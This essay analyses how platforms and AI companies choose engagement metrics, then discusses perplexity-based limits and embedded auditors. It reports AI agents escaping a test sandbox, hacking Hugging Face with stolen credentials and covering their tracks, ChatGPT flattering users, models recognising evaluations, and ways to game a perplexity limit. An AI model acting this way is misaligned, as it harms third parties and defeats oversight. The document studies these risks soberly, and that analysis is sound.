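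| Instagram: time spent, 2015–22 | Snapchat, later TikTok | Zuckerberg | Unknown | Unknown | Béjar, by 2021 | Disputed: Zuckerberg says he dropped time goals |
| TikTok: return visits and time spent, by 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Staff, from 2020 | Unknown |
| Twitter: mDAU, 2019 | Falling monthly users, a regulator's question | Unknown | Unknown | None published | Zatko, in 2022 | Musk's purchase |
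| X: "unregretted" minutes, 2022 | New owner | Musk | Unknown | What people told Musk about TikTok | Outside researchers, in 2023 | "User seconds" by 2024 |
| ChatGPT: thumbs ratings, April 2025 | Users had liked models trained on preferences | Unnamed managers | Unknown | A/B tests | Model Behavior team, before launch | Complaints within days |
| ChatGPT: 5% more daily users, October 2025 | Competition, cool reception of GPT-5 | Managers under Turley | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Revenue became the main metric |

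The record is detailed only for YouTube's switch, Facebook's MSI and the ChatGPT ratings, so any general claim about how companies choose metrics depends heavily on those three.

### Six patterns and their exceptions

The next table tests six generalizations that the leaks and lawsuits seem to support.

| Choice | Followed a fall in a business measure | Company checked it against old measures | Staff foresaw the main flaw | Fixes had to protect engagement | Top executive decided | Creators adapted |
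|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: monthly users | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| YouTube: watch time | No | No | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Facebook: MSI | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Instagram: time spent | No | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Yes | Unknown |
| TikTok: returns and time | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, date unclear | Yes | Unknown | Partly |
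| Twitter: mDAU | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| X: "unregretted" minutes | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Partly |
| ChatGPT: ratings | No | Yes | Yes | Until May 2025 | Unknown | Not applicable |
| ChatGPT: daily users | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Not applicable |

Only two choices clearly followed a fall in a business measure. Facebook's users were commenting less, and Twitter was losing monthly users. YouTube's views were rising fast when Goodrow proposed to stop maximizing them. Its managers did see plenty of room to grow, and in 2012 YouTube pointed out that the average household watched several hours of television a day. More cases fit the pattern if feared losses also count, because Instagram's leaders and ChatGPT's managers both acted when they feared losing users to a rival.

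The evidence that companies check a new target against their old measures is weaker still. YouTube's change did worse on views, as its designers expected. When YouTube extended watch time to its search results later that year, it announced that experiments had gone well: "less clicking, more watching". The change was designed to produce that result, so the result is poor evidence that YouTube had picked the right target. OpenAI's good ratings for a model trained to earn them are poor evidence for the same reason.

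Facebook did run one better check, a 2018 survey of 100,000 people that compared users of the new MSI ranking with a group held back from it for six months. The survey found no difference in general well-being, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which combined leaked documents with a workshop of 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms. If the two groups were equal in size, a survey that large would normally detect even a tiny difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. Facebook kept MSI even though Zuckerberg had publicly justified it by its benefits for well-being. The survey could have missed effects that reached both groups, such as a change in what publishers posted.

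Staff foresaw trouble in the three well-documented cases, but often only part of it. Goodrow's colleagues saw that a longer video may serve the viewer worse, but none of the published objections from 2011 mentions extremist videos. The Facebook employee who asked about controversial posts was worried about emoji reactions, although long comments carried most of the points. OpenAI's testers came closest to foreseeing the whole problem, since by their own account they identified the flattery before launch.

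The best-supported pattern is that the companies demanded more proof for changes that might lower engagement than for changes meant to raise it. TikTok's head of research capped how far screen-time tools could cut viewing. Zuckerberg would not launch a fix for downstream MSI if it reduced MSI by a "material" amount, and YouTube's staff had to estimate the lost watch time before proposing anything that might slow growth. No published document from these companies requires a team to show that a change meant to raise engagement is harmless. Instagram's hidden like counts are a partial example. The company eventually released the feature but left it off by default. According to an internal document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, whereas 35% left them hidden when they had to opt out.

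There are exceptions. Twitter removed questionable accounts even though this lowered its monthly user count, and OpenAI said after April 2025 that testers' doubts could block a model with good A/B results. The imbalance can also arise without indifference, because users' sentiment is harder to measure than viewing time. A small loss of viewing time shows up within two weeks, but a Facebook document that Cunningham and colleagues cite called measures of sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Even a manager who wanted to weigh the two fairly would usually have had a precise figure for viewing time and almost nothing for sentiment.

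Top executives did not always choose the metric. Zuckerberg and Musk did, but each controls his company, so this may reflect ownership more than metrics. At YouTube, a newly arrived engineering manager spent six months persuading the leadership. The Information credits the billion-hour goal to Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, "and his lieutenants", while the managers' own account mainly credits Mehrotra. Susan Wojcicki inherited the goal and, in words quoted by MediaPost, "cheered them on". Executives also tended to choose the goal and leave the weights, such as the five points for an angry face, to staff.

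In every case where the record covers creators, they adapted to the metric. Some on YouTube changed the length of their videos, political parties in Poland and Spain told Facebook that they had turned to attacks in their posts, and X wrote a rule against posts that push for replies. ChatGPT has no such creators, because the model writes the responses itself and training changes it directly.

Sociologists call this kind of response reactivity. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied American law schools, which the magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks each year. Schools moved money toward whatever the ranking counted, for example by funding scholarships for applicants with high test scores, and some looked for ways to improve their figures without improving the school. Facebook's publishers responded much like the law schools, but the platforms' problem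 is harder because publishers had to guess at the formula, whereas law schools could read much of theirs.

### What the companies gave up

YouTube and Facebook both accepted declines in their own numbers, which is hard to explain if companies simply pick whatever metric makes them look good and protect it. YouTube's leaders accepted a 20% overnight fall in views and an immediate loss of advertising revenue because they thought views were a bad measure. Facebook gave up 50 million hours of use a day at the end of 2017 and lost 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada, its most lucrative market.

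Other evidence suggests that companies overestimated the downsides of fixing their metrics. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before. Nieman Lab (2021) concluded that "there wasn't a trade-off after all", though staff had argued for years as if there were one. Cunningham and colleagues describe another Facebook test, in which engineers trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Adding the model to the ranking cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%, and people rated posts as more worth their time.

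Measured by what each company was trying to raise at the time, however, these sacrifices were smaller than they look. YouTube had decided to stop pursuing views. Facebook's lost minutes had earned little, and angry reactions supplied a small share of its points. No company in the nine cases knowingly accepted a large, permanent loss in the metric it was then pursuing. The closest examples are Facebook's loss of daily users and OpenAI's release of the less flattering GPT-5. Two months after that release, OpenAI's managers set a target for more daily users.

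### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the general problem in a 1975 paper, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one of his examples, society hoped that orphanages would place children in good homes, but an orphanage's budget, staff and prestige grew with the number of children living there, so its director had reasons to make adoption difficult. A product team faces a similar conflict when it has to raise return visits and is designing a tool to help people leave.

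Kerr thought one cause was managers' fascination with "objective" criteria, which leads them to reward what they can count. According to New America, several Facebook employees made the same complaint, writing that the company favored problems it could quantify, which gave staff a reason to fix bugs instead of preventing them. Another wrote that "better engineering" at Facebook meant "making something poorly, then coming back to fix it later".

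The theory fits less well where managers denied that A and B were different. Goodrow's 2011 email opened more cautiously than its subject line, with "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time", according to the blog post *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*. But Goodrow also argued that people who watched for longer were happier by definition, so the qualification had little effect. In court in February 2026, he testified that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" and is meant to give people the most value, as reported in The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). Lawyers were showing him company documents that made engagement a priority, but he may have seen no contradiction between them and his testimony.

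Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that such reward systems can be sensible. Organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may do well to reward one and rely on hope or professional pride for the other. A police department, for instance, may need its officers to do a good deal of social work. YouTube offers some support for this view. Its staff stopped recommending tabloid-style videos while their target was still hours of viewing, so a strong reward for hours did not eliminate concern for other goals. It did make that concern harder to act on, because anyone who proposed such a change had to win agreement for it first.

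Kerr proposed aligning rewards with the desired behavior. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) objects that later researchers reduced this advice to bonus plans and treated measurement and pay as enough to get what a company wants. The objection is relevant to Haugen's theory that Facebook kept downstream MSI because bonuses depended on MSI. Even if she was right, a new bonus formula would not have changed Zuckerberg's launch rule or supplied the evidence about harm that the rule left out.

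### Rival explanations

Critics most often point to advertising, and it explains Twitter's choice best, because Twitter's metric counted only people whose app or browser could show ads. Advertising also helps explain why Instagram was delayed in hiding like counts, a change that had to meet revenue requirements. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that YouTube's business works best when as many people as possible spend as much time as possible on the site, and that the company used its metrics to help set staff pay. In Goodrow's trial, the plaintiff's lawyer told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. That gave him a reason to want the company to do well, but it is weak evidence about watch time in particular, since a share price depends on many other things.

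Two facts count against advertising as a general explanation. Revenue rose when a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off ranking, yet Facebook kept its ranked feed. OpenAI released its flattering model in April 2025, months before ChatGPT showed any ads.

Competition is the best explanation for Instagram's time-spent goals and ChatGPT's 2025 target for daily users, because in both cases staff named their rivals. But competition did not always push companies toward a worse metric. By 2015 Facebook was reporting four billion video views a day, counting a view after three seconds. Reporters compared YouTube with Facebook by views, which irritated Goodrow, but he told Business Insider that views were "not a good measure for us", and YouTube did not go back to maximizing them.

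Short experiments are the main reason that OpenAI launched a flattering model. Its A/B tests measured how much people liked an answer but did not capture the possible effects of months of flattery. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically run launch tests for one or two weeks and judge teams on comparisons of six to 12 months. Even the longer comparisons may be too short. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait, from its ranking of posts. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A manager with only a month of data would have concluded that the penalties reduced activity, when in the long run they helped to keep users.

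Longer tests would still miss a lot. The same researchers found that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. This may be partly because the effects really are small, but tests on individual users also miss any change in what publishers and politicians post.

Critics usually give too little weight to the platforms' honest uncertainty. Workshop participants said there was no agreed way to estimate which weights would keep the most users over the long run. Experiments are slow and can try only a few combinations, and in ordinary usage data the effect of a comment is mixed up with the habits of people who comment. Participants had generally found that actions requiring more effort, such as a longer comment, predicted retention better, which gives some support to Facebook's 2018 weights.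 Uncertainty best explains YouTube's switch in 2012 and also explains much of MSI's design, although Facebook wanted a new metric in the first place because it feared losing users.

Uncertainty does little to excuse the companies' later decisions. By April 2020, Facebook's tests had shown that giving downstream MSI a smaller role reduced the spread of false posts, but Zuckerberg still made extending the change conditional on its effect on MSI. TikTok's managers knew that their prompt cut teenagers' use by only 1.4%, and according to Kentucky they did not change it. Both companies knew enough to do more, and the simplest explanation for why they didn't is that they were protecting their metrics.

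The platforms' best defense is that people use ranked feeds more. In one Facebook experiment, a mostly chronological feed cut time spent by 3% after 10 days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election study, the drop averaged 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. This is strong evidence against abolishing ranking, but it can't justify one set of weights over another, because it compares ranked feeds with feeds that use hardly any weights. The figures also measure use rather than preference. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall and wanted the ranked political tweets less.

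None of these explanations accounts for X, where the goal changed because the company changed owners. Facebook's early growth target does not fit them neatly either. Facebook's managers wanted a single number to coordinate their staff, and they believed growth was good.

### How far scandals distort the sample

These companies are in the sample largely because something went wrong and somebody leaked, sued or testified. This selection most weakens the claim that staff foresee the main flaw. Suppose employees raise 100 warnings about planned launches and 10 prove right. If reporters and lawyers later publish eight of the correct warnings and two of the 90 mistaken ones, staff will appear to have been right 80% of the time, when the true figure was 10%. An executive who ignored a correct warning may have had good reason to, having heard many similar ones that proved wrong.

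Selection affects the unequal burden of proof differently. The rules at Facebook and TikTok appear in documents from the time, so the companies did apply them at least once, but nobody outside can say how often the rules blocked something useful. This is less of a problem for the trigger for each choice, because companies publish many of their user figures every quarter.

Research that did not start from a scandal is less damning. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) collects cases in which companies improved their recommendations. Yahoo used the time people spent on a page to find articles worth reading, and Spotify counted a playlist as fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts in their ranking.

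Those samples lean the other way. The workshop's organizers believed in such methods before they invited anyone, and most of its evidence about unnamed platforms came from people who worked on ranking. An employer also made Stray and colleagues leave two authors' names off earlier versions of their paper, so companies influence even favorable accounts. Still, the researchers' conclusion is close to that of Facebook's frustrated staff, which matters because they started from successes and Haugen started from harm. They found that platforms fix problems one at a time, often after the problems are widespread, and that designers deal first with the ones they can see. They also warned that replacing clicks with time spent could reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

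## What the cases suggest for more capable AI

AI developers may repeat the platforms' habit of fixing problems one at a time, after they have spread. The argument for expecting this runs as follows:

1. Developers can't directly measure what they want from a model, so they use proxies, and competition influences which ones they pick.
2. They approve changes after tests that are much shorter than the time people will spend with the result.
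3. The better a system is at raising a number, the further it will exploit any gap between that number and what its developers wanted.
4. AI developers will therefore tend to fix flawed objectives late, and by then the flaws will have done more damage than a flawed feed could.

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users fits this argument well, but it is a single case, and there is a good objection to every step of the argument.

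### Better targets than clicks

Instead of clicks, AI developers can aim for other targets, such as a written specification of how a model should behave. Facebook's staff argued for years about whether anger should count as a good response to a post. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged flattery, so its staff didn't need to have a similar argument. But OpenAI's launch review had no test for flattery, so the rules did not prevent the release.

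Developers can also train a model on written principles by having another model judge which of two answers follows them better. The verdict is still a proxy, since a persuasive answer can mislead the judge as it sometimes misleads human raters. But it is a much closer proxy than a user's return visit, and developers can rewrite a principle if they find it is a bad one.

Paying customers help too, because a business notices when the software it has bought doesn't work. But only the customer gains influence by paying. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents were seeking information they needed for a task. Customer satisfaction scores would not have included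 the harm to Hugging Face, just as YouTube's viewer surveys did not include harm to people other than the viewer.

AI companies have sometimes slowed down despite competition. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In November, Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). If the companies' accounts are right, they sacrificed more by pausing than YouTube did by losing views, because YouTube had already stopped wanting views and AI developers still want better models. Competition still affects AI companies' targets. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-signed a call for limits on AI on 30 November and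 told staff three days later that revenue was now the company's most important metric.

### What a short test can miss

A short test can reveal more about a chatbot than about a feed. Anyone who typed in a bad business idea could see that the April model flattered people, whereas Facebook took a year to learn from Polish parties about their attacks. AI developers also run safety tests that can block a release. But a two-week test can't show whether someone will come to depend on a chatbot over two years.

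The timing of outside tests is a problem as well as their length. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside has seen it, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo is preparing to offer the kind of evaluation it recommends, so it stands to benefit from the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

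Apollo also lists "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. This has no counterpart in the platform cases. Facebook's ranking software behaved the same way whether or not it was part of an A/B test. If a model behaves differently when it is tested, even a long test may give the wrong result.

### More capable optimizers

Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for bringing people back. The numbers here are invented.

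| What the chatbot might do | Effect on return visits | Effect on what users would value on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Give more accurate answers | +2% | +2 |
| Flatter people | +4% | −1 |
| Find out what each person is lonely or anxious about and work on it | +10% | −8 |

A chatbot capable of only the first option will raise both numbers, so the metric will look well chosen. One that can also flatter will do so, and one that can do all three will choose the last. The metric is the same in each case, but its flaw causes harm only when the system is capable enough to exploit it.

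The best objection is that more capable AI also improves measurement. In 2020, Facebook's software for recognizing political posts missed many in the countries most at risk. Current language models would probably do much better, and X already uses one to label posts. More capable models are also better at inferring what people want. GPT-5, which was more capable than GPT-4o, flattered people less because OpenAI trained it to.

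But a model can understand what its developers want without acting on it, since training reinforces whatever scores well. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks that summer, which suggests they had some idea that people would object. The third step therefore depends on developers improving their measures as fast as their models get better at exploiting them. The platform cases offer little evidence on that, because a ranking system could only rearrange what people had already posted.

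### How late, and how much it matters

The platforms' harms are in dispute. In the 2020 experiments, changing Facebook's feed for three months had no measurable effect on political attitudes. If the harm was small, fixing it slowly did little damage, and managers may have been right not to hurry.

This objection is compatible with the claim that the companies were late by their own standards. Facebook took more than two and a half years after launching MSI to stop counting angry reactions, although an employee had asked about them before the launch. But the objection does mean that the platform record can't show that a late fix at an AI company would be a disaster, so anyone making that claim needs evidence about AI.

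OpenAI is also a counterexample because it acted quickly, withdrawing the April update within days. Users had complained at once, and an earlier version was ready. But users are unlikely to complain about a flaw they enjoy, and restoring an earlier version cannot undo irreversible actions the model has already taken outside the company. The argument is strongest for flaws that raise the company's metric and produce few complaints. It is much weaker as a general forecast, especially since most of the cases in the sample came from scandals.

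### Perplexity as a speed limit

Outsiders usually learn about a metric years after a company adopts it. In November 2026, OpenAI publicly proposed a metric for pacing AI development across the industry.

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. In pretraining, its first stage of training, it learns to do this well on a very large amount of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen:

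loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss, if the logarithm is natural

Suppose a model gave the four actual tokens in a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 2 × 4, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would score 1.

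In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures even though they help its competitors. The figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Stanciuc calls them perplexity scores, but perplexity can't be lower than 1, so they must be losses. This fits the term "log-perplexity" in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

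Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Sam Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. In Constantin's summary, they argue that limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

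Perplexity would be a limit here rather than a goal. Companies would therefore game it by looking for ways to make progress without changing the number, rather than easy ways to move it, as teams do with a goal metric.

There is still a good case for perplexity. Pachocki argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. A single number also helps people coordinate, which was Alex Schultz's argument for the active-user goal at Facebook. Rival companies need that help more than Facebook's staff did, because they have no common boss.

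### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an "excellent research tool", but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. His main evidence came from OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal gives the figures, and Lorica gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3.

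| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker of the two. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show a smaller mismatch, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining and doesn't affect this measure. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had made a similar objection to laws that assumed AI would advance mainly through larger pretraining runs.

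Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. The ChatGPT case supports this concern because user ratings entered that model through reinforcement learning. The limit would therefore shift effort toward the stage of training where a proxy like the thumbs-up button causes harm.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest how much progress a limit would fail to stop. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit agreed in 2023 might therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years. But pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more effect now. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose trained parameters are public. Capability scores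 at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the scores of the best such models (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because the developers in the study had no limit and so no reason to work around one.

Companies could also game the measure. In an extreme example from Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a company trains an excellent model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, and −log(0) is infinite, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would have to read the company's training code and data to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies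 would keep inventing better training methods during a pause and use them all at once when it ended.

They still support the proposal, partly because the industry could start with a crude standard and amend it. The platforms' record suggests that amending it would be slow. Facebook took years to correct one weight that it controlled entirely, and competitors would have to agree on every amendment.

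Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures are closer to the danger, but they leave more room to argue about what counts as passing. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than Faisal's headline suggests. It has Kaplan saying that OpenAI's speed limit "won't work", but Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" from the start and, according to Larsen and colleagues, had named progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his own idea. The sensible course is to use loss as one limit among several.

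The exchange compares well with the way Facebook chose MSI. Within two weeks of Pachocki's essay, critics had found a counterexample and a way to cheat, and had roughly estimated the effect. Outsiders had to wait more than three years to see Facebook's weights. But a proposed limit on everyone is easier to publish than one's own training objective, and OpenAI has not published the weights of the reward signals it uses to train ChatGPT.

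### Remedies and the decisions they would have changed

The table judges five common proposals against decisions in the platform and ChatGPT cases.

| Remedy | Decision it might have changed | Decision it probably would not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| User surveys and long holdouts | Approving a change that raises activity for a month and lowers it after two years | Facebook's decision to keep MSI |
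| Guardrail with a real veto | OpenAI's April 2025 launch | Zuckerberg's refusal to extend the downstream MSI fix |
| Published goals and launch rules | TikTok's limits on its screen-time tools | YouTube's switch to watch time |
| Outside auditors with internal access | TikTok's withholding of a safeguard from minors | OpenAI's April 2025 launch |
| Protection for dissenting staff | None of the well-documented ones | Facebook's launch of MSI |

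Surveys and holdouts only help managers who lack information and would act on it. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, found that MSI had not improved well-being, and kept the metric. Long holdouts are more likely to change a decision when the effect on the company's own metric eventually reverses, as it did when Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking. Long holdouts are difficult to use for AI because a two-year test would outlast several generations of models.

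Jonathan Stray and colleagues compared recommender systems with AI alignment and proposed changes that go beyond adding survey questions. They wanted better measures of whether a system serves people, a role for users in designing it, systems that learn people's values by asking them, and judgments that people make after deliberating. The trials of ranking by something other than engagement are encouraging but modest. When Smitha Milli and colleagues reranked Twitter feeds, the feeds became less angry, mostly because they left out the other political side. Facebook's test of light negative feedback had better results.

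A guardrail that gave OpenAI's uneasy testers a veto would have stopped the April model, and OpenAI later said it would give testers that power. But a veto can only block changes, and at Facebook the MSI guardrail blocked a safety fix. Adding a second guardrail against misinformation would not have got the fix approved. Facebook needed a rule that allowed safety fixes within a stated loss of engagement, or one that made managers justify the existing ranking every year.

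When a platform publishes its objectives, creators can exploit the weights. Publishing only the goal metric and the launch rule carries less risk. Nobody could exploit knowing that TikTok would reconsider its screen-time prompt if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. TikTok would have found that rule hard to defend in public, because its first measure of the prompt's success was public trust. Publication does not restrain a company that is proud of its target, as YouTube was of watch time.

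### Auditors inside AI companies

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

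This arrangement is better for the public than the one in Meta's settlement, under which the auditor's reports will apparently stay confidential. METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research has already tested the first arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR told readers so. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspected when Pachocki's essay came out that the redacted material included Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan published a loss curve less than two weeks later.

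Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. Critics also point to conflicts of interest in ordinary auditing and want stronger government oversight. Their concern applies more to Anthropic's other evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, than to METR, because Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access,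 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

An auditor with this kind of access would probably have helped at TikTok, because managers would have had more trouble withholding a safeguard from minors if someone free to publish had been reading the plan. But at OpenAI in April 2025, an auditor could only have added another opinion to those of the testers whom managers overruled.

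### The dismissals at OpenAI

Altman praised the idea of placing auditors inside AI companies, but by 19 October OpenAI had announced no plan to bring them in, IT之家 reported. By then OpenAI was in a dispute over how its staff had dealt with METR.

In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News, the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work required a high degree of trust. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also answered the researchers in an internal memo.

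In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak was METR's technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. They also feared that OpenAI would retreat from a recent safety commitment, but OpenAI told NPR it had not abandoned it.

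Nobody has published the messages, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other. Korbak and colleagues write that they acted "within the working norms of the time", which doesn't necessarily mean they followed every written policy. OpenAI calls its policies clear but has not said which ones they broke. It may have enforced rules that its staff had been ignoring with their managers' knowledge.

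Protecting dissenters would not have changed the best-documented decisions at Facebook or OpenAI, because staff spoke up and managers overruled them. It matters more for what outsiders can learn, since auditors depend on employees to show them where to look. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, but an OpenAI employee who has just seen METR's main contact lose his job will be more careful. OpenAI could reduce that fear and still keep its secrets by writing down, before the next investigation, what staff may share with an evaluator and who can approve sharing anything else.
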